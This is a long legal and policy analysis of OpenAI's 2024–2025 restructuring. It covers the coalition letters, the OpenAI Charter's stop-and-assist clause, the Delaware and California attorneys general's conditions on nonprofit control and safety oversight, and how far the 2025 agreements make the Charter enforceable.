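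The coalition's argument is weakest where it moves from OpenAI's purpose to nonprofit control, because the purpose clause quoted in the letter does not mention control of a company. OpenAI's directors could argue that a better-funded business would do more for humanity than one nobody wants to invest in. The coalition had a good answer in Altman's May 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee. He said that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused" on its long-term mission, and he listed nonprofit control first among the safeguards. The coalition asked the attorneys general to find out what had changed by September 2024.

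#### How the letter uses the Charter

The coalition argued that the certificate's plain text was enough to decide the matter. It used the Charter as supporting evidence in case a court found the text ambiguous.

The Charter's text supports the former employees' reading. OpenAI wrote that it would "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to build safe and beneficial AGI, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the mission requires OpenAI to win the race to AGI. It also wrote that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and that it expected conflicts of interest, which suggests that it saw profit as something to constrain. The stop-and-assist clause describes a situation in which competing would harm the mission.

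The coalition also used the clause against OpenAI's case for restructuring. OpenAI said it needed conventional shares to compete for investment and staff. It had also told the White House that American companies had to stay ahead of China. The coalition replied that OpenAI was not the only American developer at the frontier, so it could help American companies stay ahead by giving its computing power and researchers to another one. It urged the attorneys general to ask whether OpenAI thought that no other leading company was "mission aligned", and if so, why. To answer, OpenAI would have to name its rivals' shortcomings or admit that the clause might one day apply to them.

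#### The safeguards at stake

The letter lists six safeguards in a table, which Not For Private Gain updated in May after OpenAI changed its plan. Here are the two versions combined.

| Safeguard | Structure at the time | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders have a duty to the purpose that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
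| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | Rumoured no | No |
| Commitment to a board with an independent majority | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit for humanity's benefit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| The Charter's stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

"By default" means what Delaware law would provide if OpenAI added nothing to its documents.

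Altman had described the first five safeguards to the Senate subcommittee as features of OpenAI's structure. The last comes from the Charter, and its "Yes" means less than the others because it records only that OpenAI had made the commitment, not that anyone could enforce it. The coalition itself cautioned that even if the PBC promised to honour the Charter, it could "easily abandon" the promise "without a mission-aligned reason for doing so".

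That comment implies that, under the old structure, the nonprofit's directors could drop the stop-and-assist clause, but they would need a reason connected with the mission because they owed a duty to it. A rival's poor safety record might be a good enough reason, but the cost to investors of helping the rival would not be. An attorney general could ask for the reason and challenge a bad one.

### What the May letter added

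On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. The coalition replied that month with a shorter letter. Its five signers included Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on public benefit corporations.

They welcomed the change but argued that "control" could mean very little. A controlling shareholder can elect directors and may be able to dismiss them, but it does not run the company. The directors it elects owe the same duties as any others, which in a public benefit corporation means balancing the mission against shareholders' interests. If the directors decided that this balance favoured profit, the nonprofit could replace them, but their successors would face the same circumstances under the same law. The letter adds that shareholders had not enforced a company's public benefit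 in any reported case since Delaware passed its public benefit corporation law more than a decade before.

The letter contrasted this with the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company. It told the attorneys general that OpenAI's "adherence to the mission and Charter is enforceable by you" because of that agreement and the nonprofit's control of the business.

The April letter used the Charter to interpret a duty that came from the certificate. The second letter makes a bolder claim, that the attorneys general could enforce the Charter itself through a chain of contract and control.

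To preserve that position, the coalition asked for the PBC's certificate to include a primary duty to the mission and the Charter, and for a way to enforce that duty. It proposed either giving the nonprofit contractual powers at least as strong as its existing ones, including the power to dismiss the PBC's directors and executives, or using the certificate to set up some other form of independent oversight. OpenAI negotiated further with both states before completing its restructuring that October.

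### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's fullest public answer is the letter its lawyers sent to California's attorney general on 15 May 2025. They were replying to a 9 April petition from a different group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, so they did not address the coalition's arguments one by one. But much of their reply applies to both groups.

OpenAI's lawyers mainly argued that critics were attacking a plan that no longer existed. OpenAI said that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. It denied that anyone had diverted charitable assets, saying that the nonprofit had transferred assets to the for-profit company in 2019 for a stake that an independent valuation had found fair. It also said that many investors had since declined to invest because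 of the capped-profit structure, and that others had made their money conditional on changing it. OpenAI argued that if it could not compete for funds, companies without a charitable mission would build AGI instead. It cited Mozilla, the nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser, as a charity that pursues its purpose through a business.

The power to remove directors addressed one of the May letter's concerns but not the more basic one, which was what duties those directors would have. The letter stated that they would have to balance the public benefit, the interests of people affected by the company and the interests of shareholders, which is the rule the coalition was objecting to.

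OpenAI's lawyers cited the Charter three times, for the definition of AGI, the mission, and the statement that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". They used the third citation to help justify raising more capital. They did not mention the stop-and-assist clause or the sentence about a primary fiduciary duty to humanity.

The lawyers also shortened a quotation from the notice to investors, which states that the company's duty to the mission "and the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter" take precedence over profit. They replaced the words about the Charter with an ellipsis, leaving only the mission. They may have done this for brevity, but the coalition relied on the omitted words.

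OpenAI's lawyers even quoted the former employees' brief, which the judge had refused two weeks earlier. They wrote that, as the employees had "noted", the structure adopted in 2019 was "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent" and a "fundamental safeguard" against straying from the charitable purpose. The lawyers wanted to show that creating a for-profit company had been consistent with the mission. But they also in effect endorsed the employees' account of why nonprofit control mattered, which would be awkward for OpenAI if it ever tried to remove that control.

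OpenAI said less in public. It responded to the brief by saying that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere and our mission will remain the same", according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform*. It added that a public benefit corporation was the structure used by xAI and by Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The comparison leaves out the issue the former employees raised, because neither competitor's business began inside a charity. The April letter makes the similar point that OpenAI's competitors are not nonprofits with a duty to the public.

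### The Charter as a source of duties

The employees' brief and the two letters use the Charter in two ways, as a source of duties for OpenAI's directors and as evidence of what the certificate requires. The two uses need separate tests because a document can be good evidence of a duty without creating one.

The best support for the first view comes from 2019. When someone asked Brockman online why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, he answered that it needed to write its own rules, and the first he listed was "Fiduciary duty to the charter". The investor and employee agreements that OpenAI announced that year also put the Charter first. So OpenAI's leaders said they had created such a duty, and at least one contract contained language to that effect.

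But the notice's wording may have less force than Brockman suggested. The notice ranks the Charter's principles above profit, and the coalition read this as imposing a duty. It can also be read as a rule for settling conflicts between the two, which would protect directors who followed the Charter at investors' expense without requiring them to follow it. The wording allows either reading, but the second fits better with the notice's purpose of warning investors.

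The agreement would also have been difficult for the attorneys general to enforce because they were not parties to it. They would have had to show that the nonprofit's directors betrayed its purpose by letting the business ignore the Charter. That argument again depends on the certificate. In October 2025, OpenAI's business gave up the form of company to which the agreement belonged. The following month, the coalition itself concluded that the stop-and-assist clause does not legally bind the PBC.

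A former employee who relied on the Charter might have a personal claim for a broken or dishonest promise, but that reliance would not create a duty to run OpenAI for humanity's benefit.

### The Charter as evidence of what the mission means

The second view is stronger because a court would only have to consider the Charter when deciding what "benefits all of humanity" requires. The certificate already binds the nonprofit's directors, and the attorneys general can already enforce it.

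OpenAI would have trouble objecting to others using the Charter as evidence of its mission, since it does the same. In a court filing on 9 April 2025, two days before the former employees offered their brief, OpenAI (2025) gave its mission "as stated in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter", and it repeated this in the May letter to California. An attorney general could reply that if OpenAI can use the Charter to prove what its mission is, the Charter can also be used to explain what that mission means.

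The Charter is a poor guide to what the founders meant by the original certificate, which they had filed more than two years earlier. It is more useful for interpreting the clause as amended in 2020, because OpenAI had already explained in the Charter a phrase that it then added to the certificate. A lawyer would still want to know what the directors discussed when they approved the amendment. If they consulted the Charter, there would be a much stronger case that the phrase means the same thing in both documents.

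A more serious weakness is that OpenAI wrote most of the Charter as strategy. OpenAI introduced the four principles as the ones it uses "to execute on" its mission, so they describe how it planned to pursue the mission in 2018. Directors can change a charity's strategy without changing its purpose. The sentence about considering the mission fulfilled if others succeed is better evidence of that purpose than the stop-and-assist clause, because it explains what counts as success, though the clause is the more famous promise.

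A court that read the Charter would also read the parts that favour OpenAI. The company wrote in the 2018 document that it expected to need "substantial resources" and that safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Directors who wanted to raise billions of dollars could cite both statements. The Charter also does not promise that the nonprofit will keep control of the business, which was the main issue in April 2025. The coalition had to rely on Altman's testimony and OpenAI's 2019 announcement for that point.

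OpenAI's freedom to revise the Charter matters less here than it does for the first view. If the Charter were a source of duties, OpenAI could remove a duty by editing the page. If the Charter is used as evidence, the question would be what the words of the certificate meant when the nonprofit adopted them in 2020, and a later edit would not change what OpenAI had published by then. Still, OpenAI could argue that it kept the principles out of the certificate so that it could change them, and that a court should not add them by interpretation.

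The Charter might also never come up, because a Delaware judge who thought the purpose clause was clear would apply it without looking at other documents. If the judge found the clause ambiguous, the Charter would help most in an extreme case, such as directors claiming that the mission obliged them to reach AGI first at any cost. It would help much less against directors who accepted that the mission came first but chose a debatable way of pursuing it, since courts usually leave that choice to directors.

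## How did the attorneys general change the restructuring?

The attorneys general of Delaware and California got OpenAI to drop a December 2024 plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that gave money to good causes. Under the version both states accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to choose the company's directors and to halt the release of a model, but gave up direct management of the business and its special claim to AGI.

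Neither attorney general had to approve the restructuring, but either could have sued to stop it. A lawsuit was a serious threat because some investors had made their funding conditional on OpenAI restructuring soon.

### How the reviews began

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, started asking both states to investigate OpenAI after the nonprofit's board failed to remove Altman in November 2023. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, argued that OpenAI no longer operated like a nonprofit and should have to become an ordinary business, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Weissman said whoever took control should then pay a premium for that control to a charity with no ties to OpenAI. His model was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets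 into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. In October 2024 he estimated the premium for OpenAI at $30 billion or more.

Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024, soon after news reports that OpenAI planned to take its core business out of the nonprofit's control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she wanted the safety mission to come before the PBC's financial interests. She also wanted the nonprofit to stay in control and get a fair deal on money and access to OpenAI's technology.

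State interventions like this one usually concern nonprofit hospitals, Jennings's spokesman, Mat Marshall, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, took part in the talks with OpenAI. To support him, Jennings hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and, as financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. Because Delaware had its own bank, it did not have to rely on advisers paid by OpenAI to value the nonprofit's stake.

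California deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024 to ask about its restructuring plan, how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and what those assets were worth. He noted that the nonprofit's founding document irrevocably dedicates its assets to its charitable purpose. California may have started its review before Delaware, since Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half.

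Meta wrote to Bonta six days after Lamerdin's letter, warning of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if start-ups could use a charity's tax advantages until they began making money. Meta competes with OpenAI and had an obvious interest in slowing it down, but its point about taxes is reasonable.

### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI (2024) published its plan on 27 December. The for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and it would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the company at a value set by independent financial advisers. The nonprofit would also hire staff for charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science", which does not mention AI safety.

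OpenAI wanted conventional shares to attract investors. It also complained that the existing structure did not let its board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Critics agreed, but they saw this restriction as the structure's main strength.

The plan also put the special treatment of AGI in doubt. Fortune (2024) noted that investors would get no financial benefit from AGI under the existing arrangements, and expected that exception to change. OpenAI wrote that it now saw the mission as "a continuous objective" rather than the creation of one particular system. If AGI arrives gradually, it is unclear when a rule that depends on OpenAI having built it would take effect.

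### Pressure from outside, and the reversal in May

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, wanted Bonta to go much further than revising the plan. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 9 April, they asked him to sue OpenAI and halt the restructuring. They also wanted the nonprofit's charitable assets fully valued and then transferred to one or more independent charities.

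The petitioners accepted that the 2019 move into a for-profit subsidiary was "technically acceptable", because the nonprofit's board stayed in control. But they argued that the board had been unable to use that control in November 2023, when people with a financial interest in OpenAI got Altman's dismissal reversed. They also objected to the 2020 certificate amendment that removed the aim of open-sourcing technology. In their view, OpenAI could not put assets it had built with earlier donations toward the new purpose.

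The petition relied on the health-care conversions of the 1990s as precedent. OpenAI replied in its May letter to California that those cases rested on a statute about nonprofit health facilities, and that it was no longer planning a conversion anyway. It also said that the nonprofit had emerged from the events of November 2023 "stronger than ever", with five new independent directors and a tougher policy on conflicts of interest. The new directors are a real change, but their appointment doesn't show that the board could now win a dispute with Altman and the investors.

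OpenAI (2025) had already announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who helped write Not For Private Gain's assessment of the deal, also credits outside campaigners with strengthening the attorneys general's resolve.

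OpenAI may also have had its own reasons for the changes. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit as a defence against Musk's takeover bid. The power to choose directors, which is central to the final structure, may therefore have been less of a concession than it looks. This doesn't apply to the limits on how directors make safety decisions, because those limits don't help keep out a hostile bidder.

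Altman announced in the same post that OpenAI would remove its caps on investors' profits. He wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". The nonprofit would lose its right to all profits above the caps and get ordinary shares instead.

### The letter on child safety

In September 2025, the reviews expanded to cover chatbot safety after news reports linked conversations with chatbots to suicides. Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, and on 5 September they wrote to the company that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to the Associated Press article *Attorney generals warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). They called the recent deaths "unacceptable". *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer,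 Stempson and colleagues, 2025) adds that they sent the letter to OpenAI's board and reminded it that the restructuring plan "is subject to review".

The attorneys general wrote that deploying AI safely "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", as quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. This is a broad reading, because the mission is about AGI and the letter was about a chatbot already on sale. A court might accept it, since the 2020 certificate also mentions efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely. If this reading is right, the attorneys general can use the mission against OpenAI's ordinary products without waiting for AGI.

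The resulting condition is weak. In the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with the nonprofit, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", without specifying which measures or how well they must work.

### October 2025

OpenAI gave formal notice of the restructuring on 10 and 13 October. Representatives of OpenAI and California signed the memorandum dated 27 October. On 28 October, Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection and OpenAI completed the restructuring. Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan".

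Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two states' documents, including one on the OpenAI Charter. The table compares the final structure with the earlier one and with the December 2024 plan.

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the board | The nonprofit's board managed the business | The nonprofit would have had a minority shareholder's powers | The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them |
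| Priority of the mission | Ahead of profit in every decision | Balanced against other interests | Ahead of profit on safety and security, balanced against other interests elsewhere |
| Safety decisions | The nonprofit had the final say | No role for the nonprofit | A committee of the nonprofit can halt a release |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, by a 2023 report, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19%, with no right to profits above a cap | 26%, valued at about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
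| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right for the nonprofit |

The final structure is much closer to the old one than the December plan was. The biggest loss from the old structure, shown in the first row, is that the nonprofit chooses the company's directors instead of managing the company, which gives it less direct control.

### How the main conditions work

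#### Choosing and removing directors

The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors through special shares called Class N common stock. It would keep that right even if its 26% stake shrank.

The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue more Class N stock, to create most other kinds of shares that could vote on directors, to change its mission or to sell the company. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a material cut in the Class N rights. Bonta's office can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. But the memorandum also leaves the nonprofit's board free to give up its Class N stock.

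The nonprofit can remove a PBC director at any time. Not For Private Gain found in the PBC's certificate that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share counts equally and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares. This protection is strong for now but will weaken if the PBC sells new shares and the nonprofit's percentage falls.

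The nonprofit's control over the chief executive has also become less direct. In November 2023, a majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, dismissing him takes two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a newsletter summary of evidence from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert witness. The higher threshold made little difference at first, because the PBC began with six non-employee directors, and two-thirds and a simple majority of six are both four votes. The more important change is that the PBC's board now makes the decision, so a nonprofit that wanted a new chief executive might have to replace the directors first.

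#### Considering only the mission on safety

The PBC's certificate makes an exception to the usual balancing of interests for "safety and security issues". Directors must consider only the mission on these issues, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

Suppose OpenAI's staff found that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Directors deciding whether to delay the model could not count the lost revenue as a reason to release it. They would still balance profit against the mission when setting the price of ChatGPT or deciding what to lobby for. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict.

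The states did not fully define "safety and security issues". The phrase includes everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, so the committee can widen the rule by taking up new subjects. The rule also limits directors' reasons more than their decisions. A director could still support releasing a risky model by arguing that people would benefit from it or that the revenue would pay for safety research, because both arguments are about the mission.

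#### Halting a release

Both states required the Safety and Security Committee to remain part of the nonprofit. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require extra safeguards or stop a release even if the model falls within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own policies. Because the committee sits outside the PBC, the PBC has to sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security decisions.

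The committee already had these powers, which the attorneys general preserved as a safeguard. Preserving them still mattered because the December plan gave the nonprofit no part in running the business. Not For Private Gain calls the approval right the most important improvement on that plan.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, can't be a director of the PBC. He may attend all of the PBC's board and committee meetings and must receive the information its directors receive. In November 2025 the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All three also sat on the PBC's board, so most of the people who could stop a release also had duties to the company that would lose money if they did. The mission-only rule covers their work on the committee but can't remove the pressure they would face from colleagues and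 investors.

Whitmer worried most about staffing. The committee had four part-time members and no permanent employees, and he said that leaving the job to "four volunteer corporate directors" would be "a big failure mode". The memorandum offers a way to fix this by requiring the PBC to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

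#### Directors who serve only the nonprofit

When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only one of the nonprofit's eight directors who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The states required a second such director within a year. Delaware asked for at least two directors in total who serve only the nonprofit, while California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee chair. OpenAI could meet either requirement by taking an existing director off the PBC's board, but Not For Private Gain hoped it would appoint someone new with expertise in safety.

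Even with two such directors, up to six of the eight could sit on both boards. Those who do must take annual training on their duties to each board. The PBC's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers, which is odd because the training is meant to teach directors when to put the nonprofit's purpose ahead of the PBC.

A majority of the PBC's directors must also be independent, meaning they don't work for the company and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's board decides who meets that standard. Not For Private Gain doubted that the board would be strict enough, because some directors OpenAI already counted as independent had ties to it through other companies.

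#### Reports and meetings

The PBC must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Delaware law does not otherwise require public benefit corporations to report to the public. Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from the PBC must be available every quarter.

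These meetings regularly give California information that it previously had to open an inquiry to get. But the memorandum does not specify what the public report must contain, so OpenAI is largely free to choose how it measures progress.

### The money

The nonprofit's new stake is thirteen times as large as its old direct stake, which was reportedly about 2%. The old stake would be worth about $10 billion at the PBC's valuation of roughly $500 billion.

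The nonprofit gave up its right to profits above the caps, a right that would have been most valuable if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. OpenAI had designed the caps for that case, so that the gains from AGI would go to humanity and not to investors. Under the new terms, the nonprofit shares further gains only in proportion to its stake.

The warrant, a right to acquire shares later on terms fixed in advance, gives the nonprofit back some of this. OpenAI says the nonprofit will receive "significant additional equity" if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and that the number of shares it receives will grow with the price. If the PBC's total number of shares stayed the same, such a rise would make the company worth more than $5 trillion.

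In November 2025, Not For Private Gain could not judge whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI had not disclosed the warrant's full terms or the details of the caps. It also worried that the warrant would reward the nonprofit for rapid growth, even when the public would be better off if OpenAI slowed down.

Public Citizen objected to the whole approach. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, it urged both states to reject an earlier version of the restructuring that would have given the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. That objection is about who runs OpenAI, so a larger stake would not resolve it.

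### AGI

Under the old structure, Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. The nonprofit could then have chosen not to sell AGI if it thought that was best for humanity.

OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement on the day the restructuring closed. It now requires an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including models that count as AGI. Neither state's conditions reserve AGI for the nonprofit, so the nonprofit's influence over AGI depends on its general powers over directors and safety.

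Whitmer and his co-authors called this "a poignant loss", though they accepted that the old rule would have been hard to combine with selling shares to the public. They had good reason to regret it, because OpenAI had created its for-profit arm to fund AGI that the nonprofit would govern. The restructuring kept the for-profit arm but dropped that form of governance. A power to halt unsafe releases does not replace the nonprofit's governance, because a model that is safe to release can still concentrate wealth.

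### Assessments of the deal

Jennings said the terms would let OpenAI remain an innovator while "reinforcing guardrails" around its technology. Bonta said he had secured the proper use of charitable assets, priority for safety and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. Staying in California has little to do with a mission to benefit all of humanity. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs, offices and tax revenue, which suggests that California was also bargaining for its own economy.

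OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made "several changes" after talking to the attorneys general, and that the changes had made OpenAI better. He did not list the changes. He gave more space to the nonprofit's plan to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI, which was not one of the states' conditions.

Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a public benefit corporation is "a clear and durable vehicle" for goals beyond profit, and that he liked seeing OpenAI use one. OpenAI had already proposed this type of company in December 2024, so his comment doesn't help much in judging what the attorneys general added. In his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Delaware Senator Chris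 Coons said he was "thrilled" because a nonprofit would stay in control while the company got the flexibility to compete.

Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and compared the nonprofit to a corporate foundation that serves its parent company. He said there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, but the dismissal lasted only days, so the episode mostly supports Weissman's doubts.

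Other critics focused on the two boards. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described them as virtually identical and said that the nonprofit's directors largely defer to Altman. OpenAI says it overlapped the boards "to avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit, since directors who sit on both boards know what the business is doing, and under the old structure a single board ran everything.

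The overlap matters more now because the directors' duties have changed. Under the old structure, they had to put the mission first in every decision. Since October 2025, most of them have also had to consider shareholders' interests when they act for the PBC, except on safety and security. If they come to think mainly as PBC directors, they are unlikely to use the nonprofit's powers against their own decisions. Not For Private Gain concluded that the power to appoint and dismiss directors would then be "effectively meaningless" for protecting the mission, and would mostly shield the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

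Whitmer thought the result was clearly better than the December plan. He found it harder to call a great deal compared with the structure it replaced, and considered it "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". His ranking seems right, because the attorneys general saved the nonprofit's most important powers over safety but left them with directors who, apart from Kolter, also had to look after the company's shareholders.

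## What legal weight did the 2025 agreements give the Charter?

The 2025 agreements gave the Charter some legal weight, though much less than the mission has. California's attorney general could sue if OpenAI took the Charter off its website, but would have a harder case if OpenAI left it up and didn't follow it. The PBC's directors have no separate duty to follow the Charter, because OpenAI left the Charter's principles out of the PBC's certificate of incorporation. Members of the public probably can't enforce the agreements at all.

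### What the two states wrote

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed covers the Charter in one sentence, in paragraph 4. Under that paragraph, the PBC "will publish" the Charter "as published at" its web address. It describes the Charter as setting out "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

The last part comes from the Charter page, where OpenAI introduces the Charter as the principles it uses "to execute on" its mission, a line quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. The memorandum puts that line in the future tense and makes the PBC its subject. It leaves out every passage in which OpenAI wrote "we commit".

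Delaware's Charter term is paragraph 3 of its Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain cites both that paragraph and California's paragraph 4 for the phrase "the principles the PBC will use to execute [its] Mission". The two states also used nearly identical wording for the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters, so they probably agreed on the wording of the Charter term as well.

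The Delaware Department of Justice's public announcement goes further. It lists the commitments Jennings had secured, one of which includes "the PBC using the principles in the 'OpenAI Charter'". That wording describes conduct, and the announcement gives the Charter's web address only as its location. A press release can't add terms to the statement it announces, but this one came out the same day and is good evidence of what Jennings thought OpenAI had accepted.

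### Publishing the Charter or following it

OpenAI could most easily argue that paragraph 4 only requires publishing a web page, because "publish" is the main verb and the rest of the sentence describes the document. The drafters did not write that the PBC "shall follow" the Charter, though they used plainer commands elsewhere. Under paragraph 6, for instance, the nonprofit's board "shall cause" the nonprofit to carry out its charitable purpose.

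If that argument is right, OpenAI could leave the Charter online, act against every principle in it and still comply. A court would be reluctant to accept this, because California courts try to give effect to every part of a contract. The words about principles the PBC "will use" would add nothing if the only duty were to publish. The attorney general could also argue that the state had little reason to bargain for a page that had already been online for seven years.

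Not For Private Gain has described the term both ways. In November 2025 it wrote that the attorneys general had required the PBC to "adopt" the Charter. The compliance table in its September 2026 review summarised the same paragraphs as "The PBC publishes the OpenAI Charter" and rated OpenAI compliant because the Charter's web page was still up. Elsewhere the review used "adopt" again. The coalition may have rated what it could check, since anyone can see a web page but few people outside OpenAI can see how its directors make decisions.

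The most likely reading is that the PBC has to do both, but that "use" is a loose requirement. Directors can use a principle by taking it seriously and still decide against it in a particular case. The principles are also meant to serve the mission, so directors who honestly concluded that one no longer did could argue that setting it aside was consistent with paragraph 4. The state would have a strong case if OpenAI announced that the Charter no longer guided its decisions, or if board records showed that directors had never considered it, but a weak one if it objected to a single product launch because critics thought the product concentrated power.

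### Which version of the Charter counts

Paragraph 4 gives a web address for the Charter but no date, and the memorandum does not reproduce the Charter's text. OpenAI could argue that the term covers whatever appears at that address, so editing the page would change the commitment. It could point out that the drafters specified a version when they wanted one. They defined the nonprofit's mission as the one "currently codified" in its certificate, and the Safety and Security Committee's powers as those in a written consent "dated September 15, 2024".

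The attorney general has the better argument. Courts usually take a reference to an outside document to mean the version that existed when the parties signed, unless the parties wrote something like "as amended from time to time". The drafters put "OpenAI Charter" in quotation marks, as the name of a particular document, and it had been posted at that address since 2018. OpenAI's reading would also let the company make the term meaningless without breaching it, by replacing the four principles with a sentence about making good products.

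Even if a court accepted that the page could change, OpenAI would not be free to remove its substance. Every California contract includes an implied duty of good faith, which stops one side from destroying what the other bargained for. Fixing a link or updating an example would be harmless, but deleting the stop-and-assist clause would probably breach that duty. Changes in between are harder to judge. For example, OpenAI published a newer set of principles in April 2026, and a court might accept a document that merged them with the Charter and kept the Charter's substance.

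### A promise or a statement of fact

The memorandum lists its terms under the heading "Representations", followed by the line "It is therefore agreed". This is odd because a representation is a statement that something is true, while an agreed term is normally a promise to do something.

If paragraph 4 is a promise, the state needs to show only that OpenAI did not keep it, but if it is a representation, the state has to show that it was false when OpenAI made it. A statement about what the PBC "will use" concerns the future, so it could have been false in October 2025 only if OpenAI did not then intend to use the principles. That would be as hard to prove as promissory fraud was for Musk.

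Paragraph 4 is best read as a continuing promise that is also one of the statements the attorney general relied on. The memorandum has no end date, and its list of representations includes annual public reports and quarterly meetings, which could only happen after the restructuring closed. OpenAI could find some support for the narrower reading in the introduction, where the attorney general "understands" that the representations "will be implemented as part of the Recapitalization". It might claim that everything on the list had to be true only on the day the restructuring closed, and that having the Charter online that day was enough.

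OpenAI would have more trouble arguing that the memorandum is not a contract. Some memoranda of understanding aren't contracts, and OpenAI called its memorandum with Microsoft "non-binding" in a statement before the restructuring, but the California memorandum has no such label. Its signers confirmed that they had authority to "bind their respective Party", and each side gave something, with the attorney general promising not to object to the restructuring.

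### How the promise reaches the PBC

The parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit. The PBC did not sign it, and OpenAI filed the PBC's certificate of incorporation on 28 October, the day after the memorandum's date. Although the memorandum defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit "together with its subsidiaries", paragraph 23 limits the memorandum's terms to the parties.

The promise that the PBC would publish the Charter therefore came from the nonprofit. A parent company can legally promise that its subsidiary will do something, and it is in breach if the subsidiary doesn't. The nonprofit no longer manages the business, so it can't order an employee to restore the Charter's web page, but it can remove directors who refuse to have it restored.

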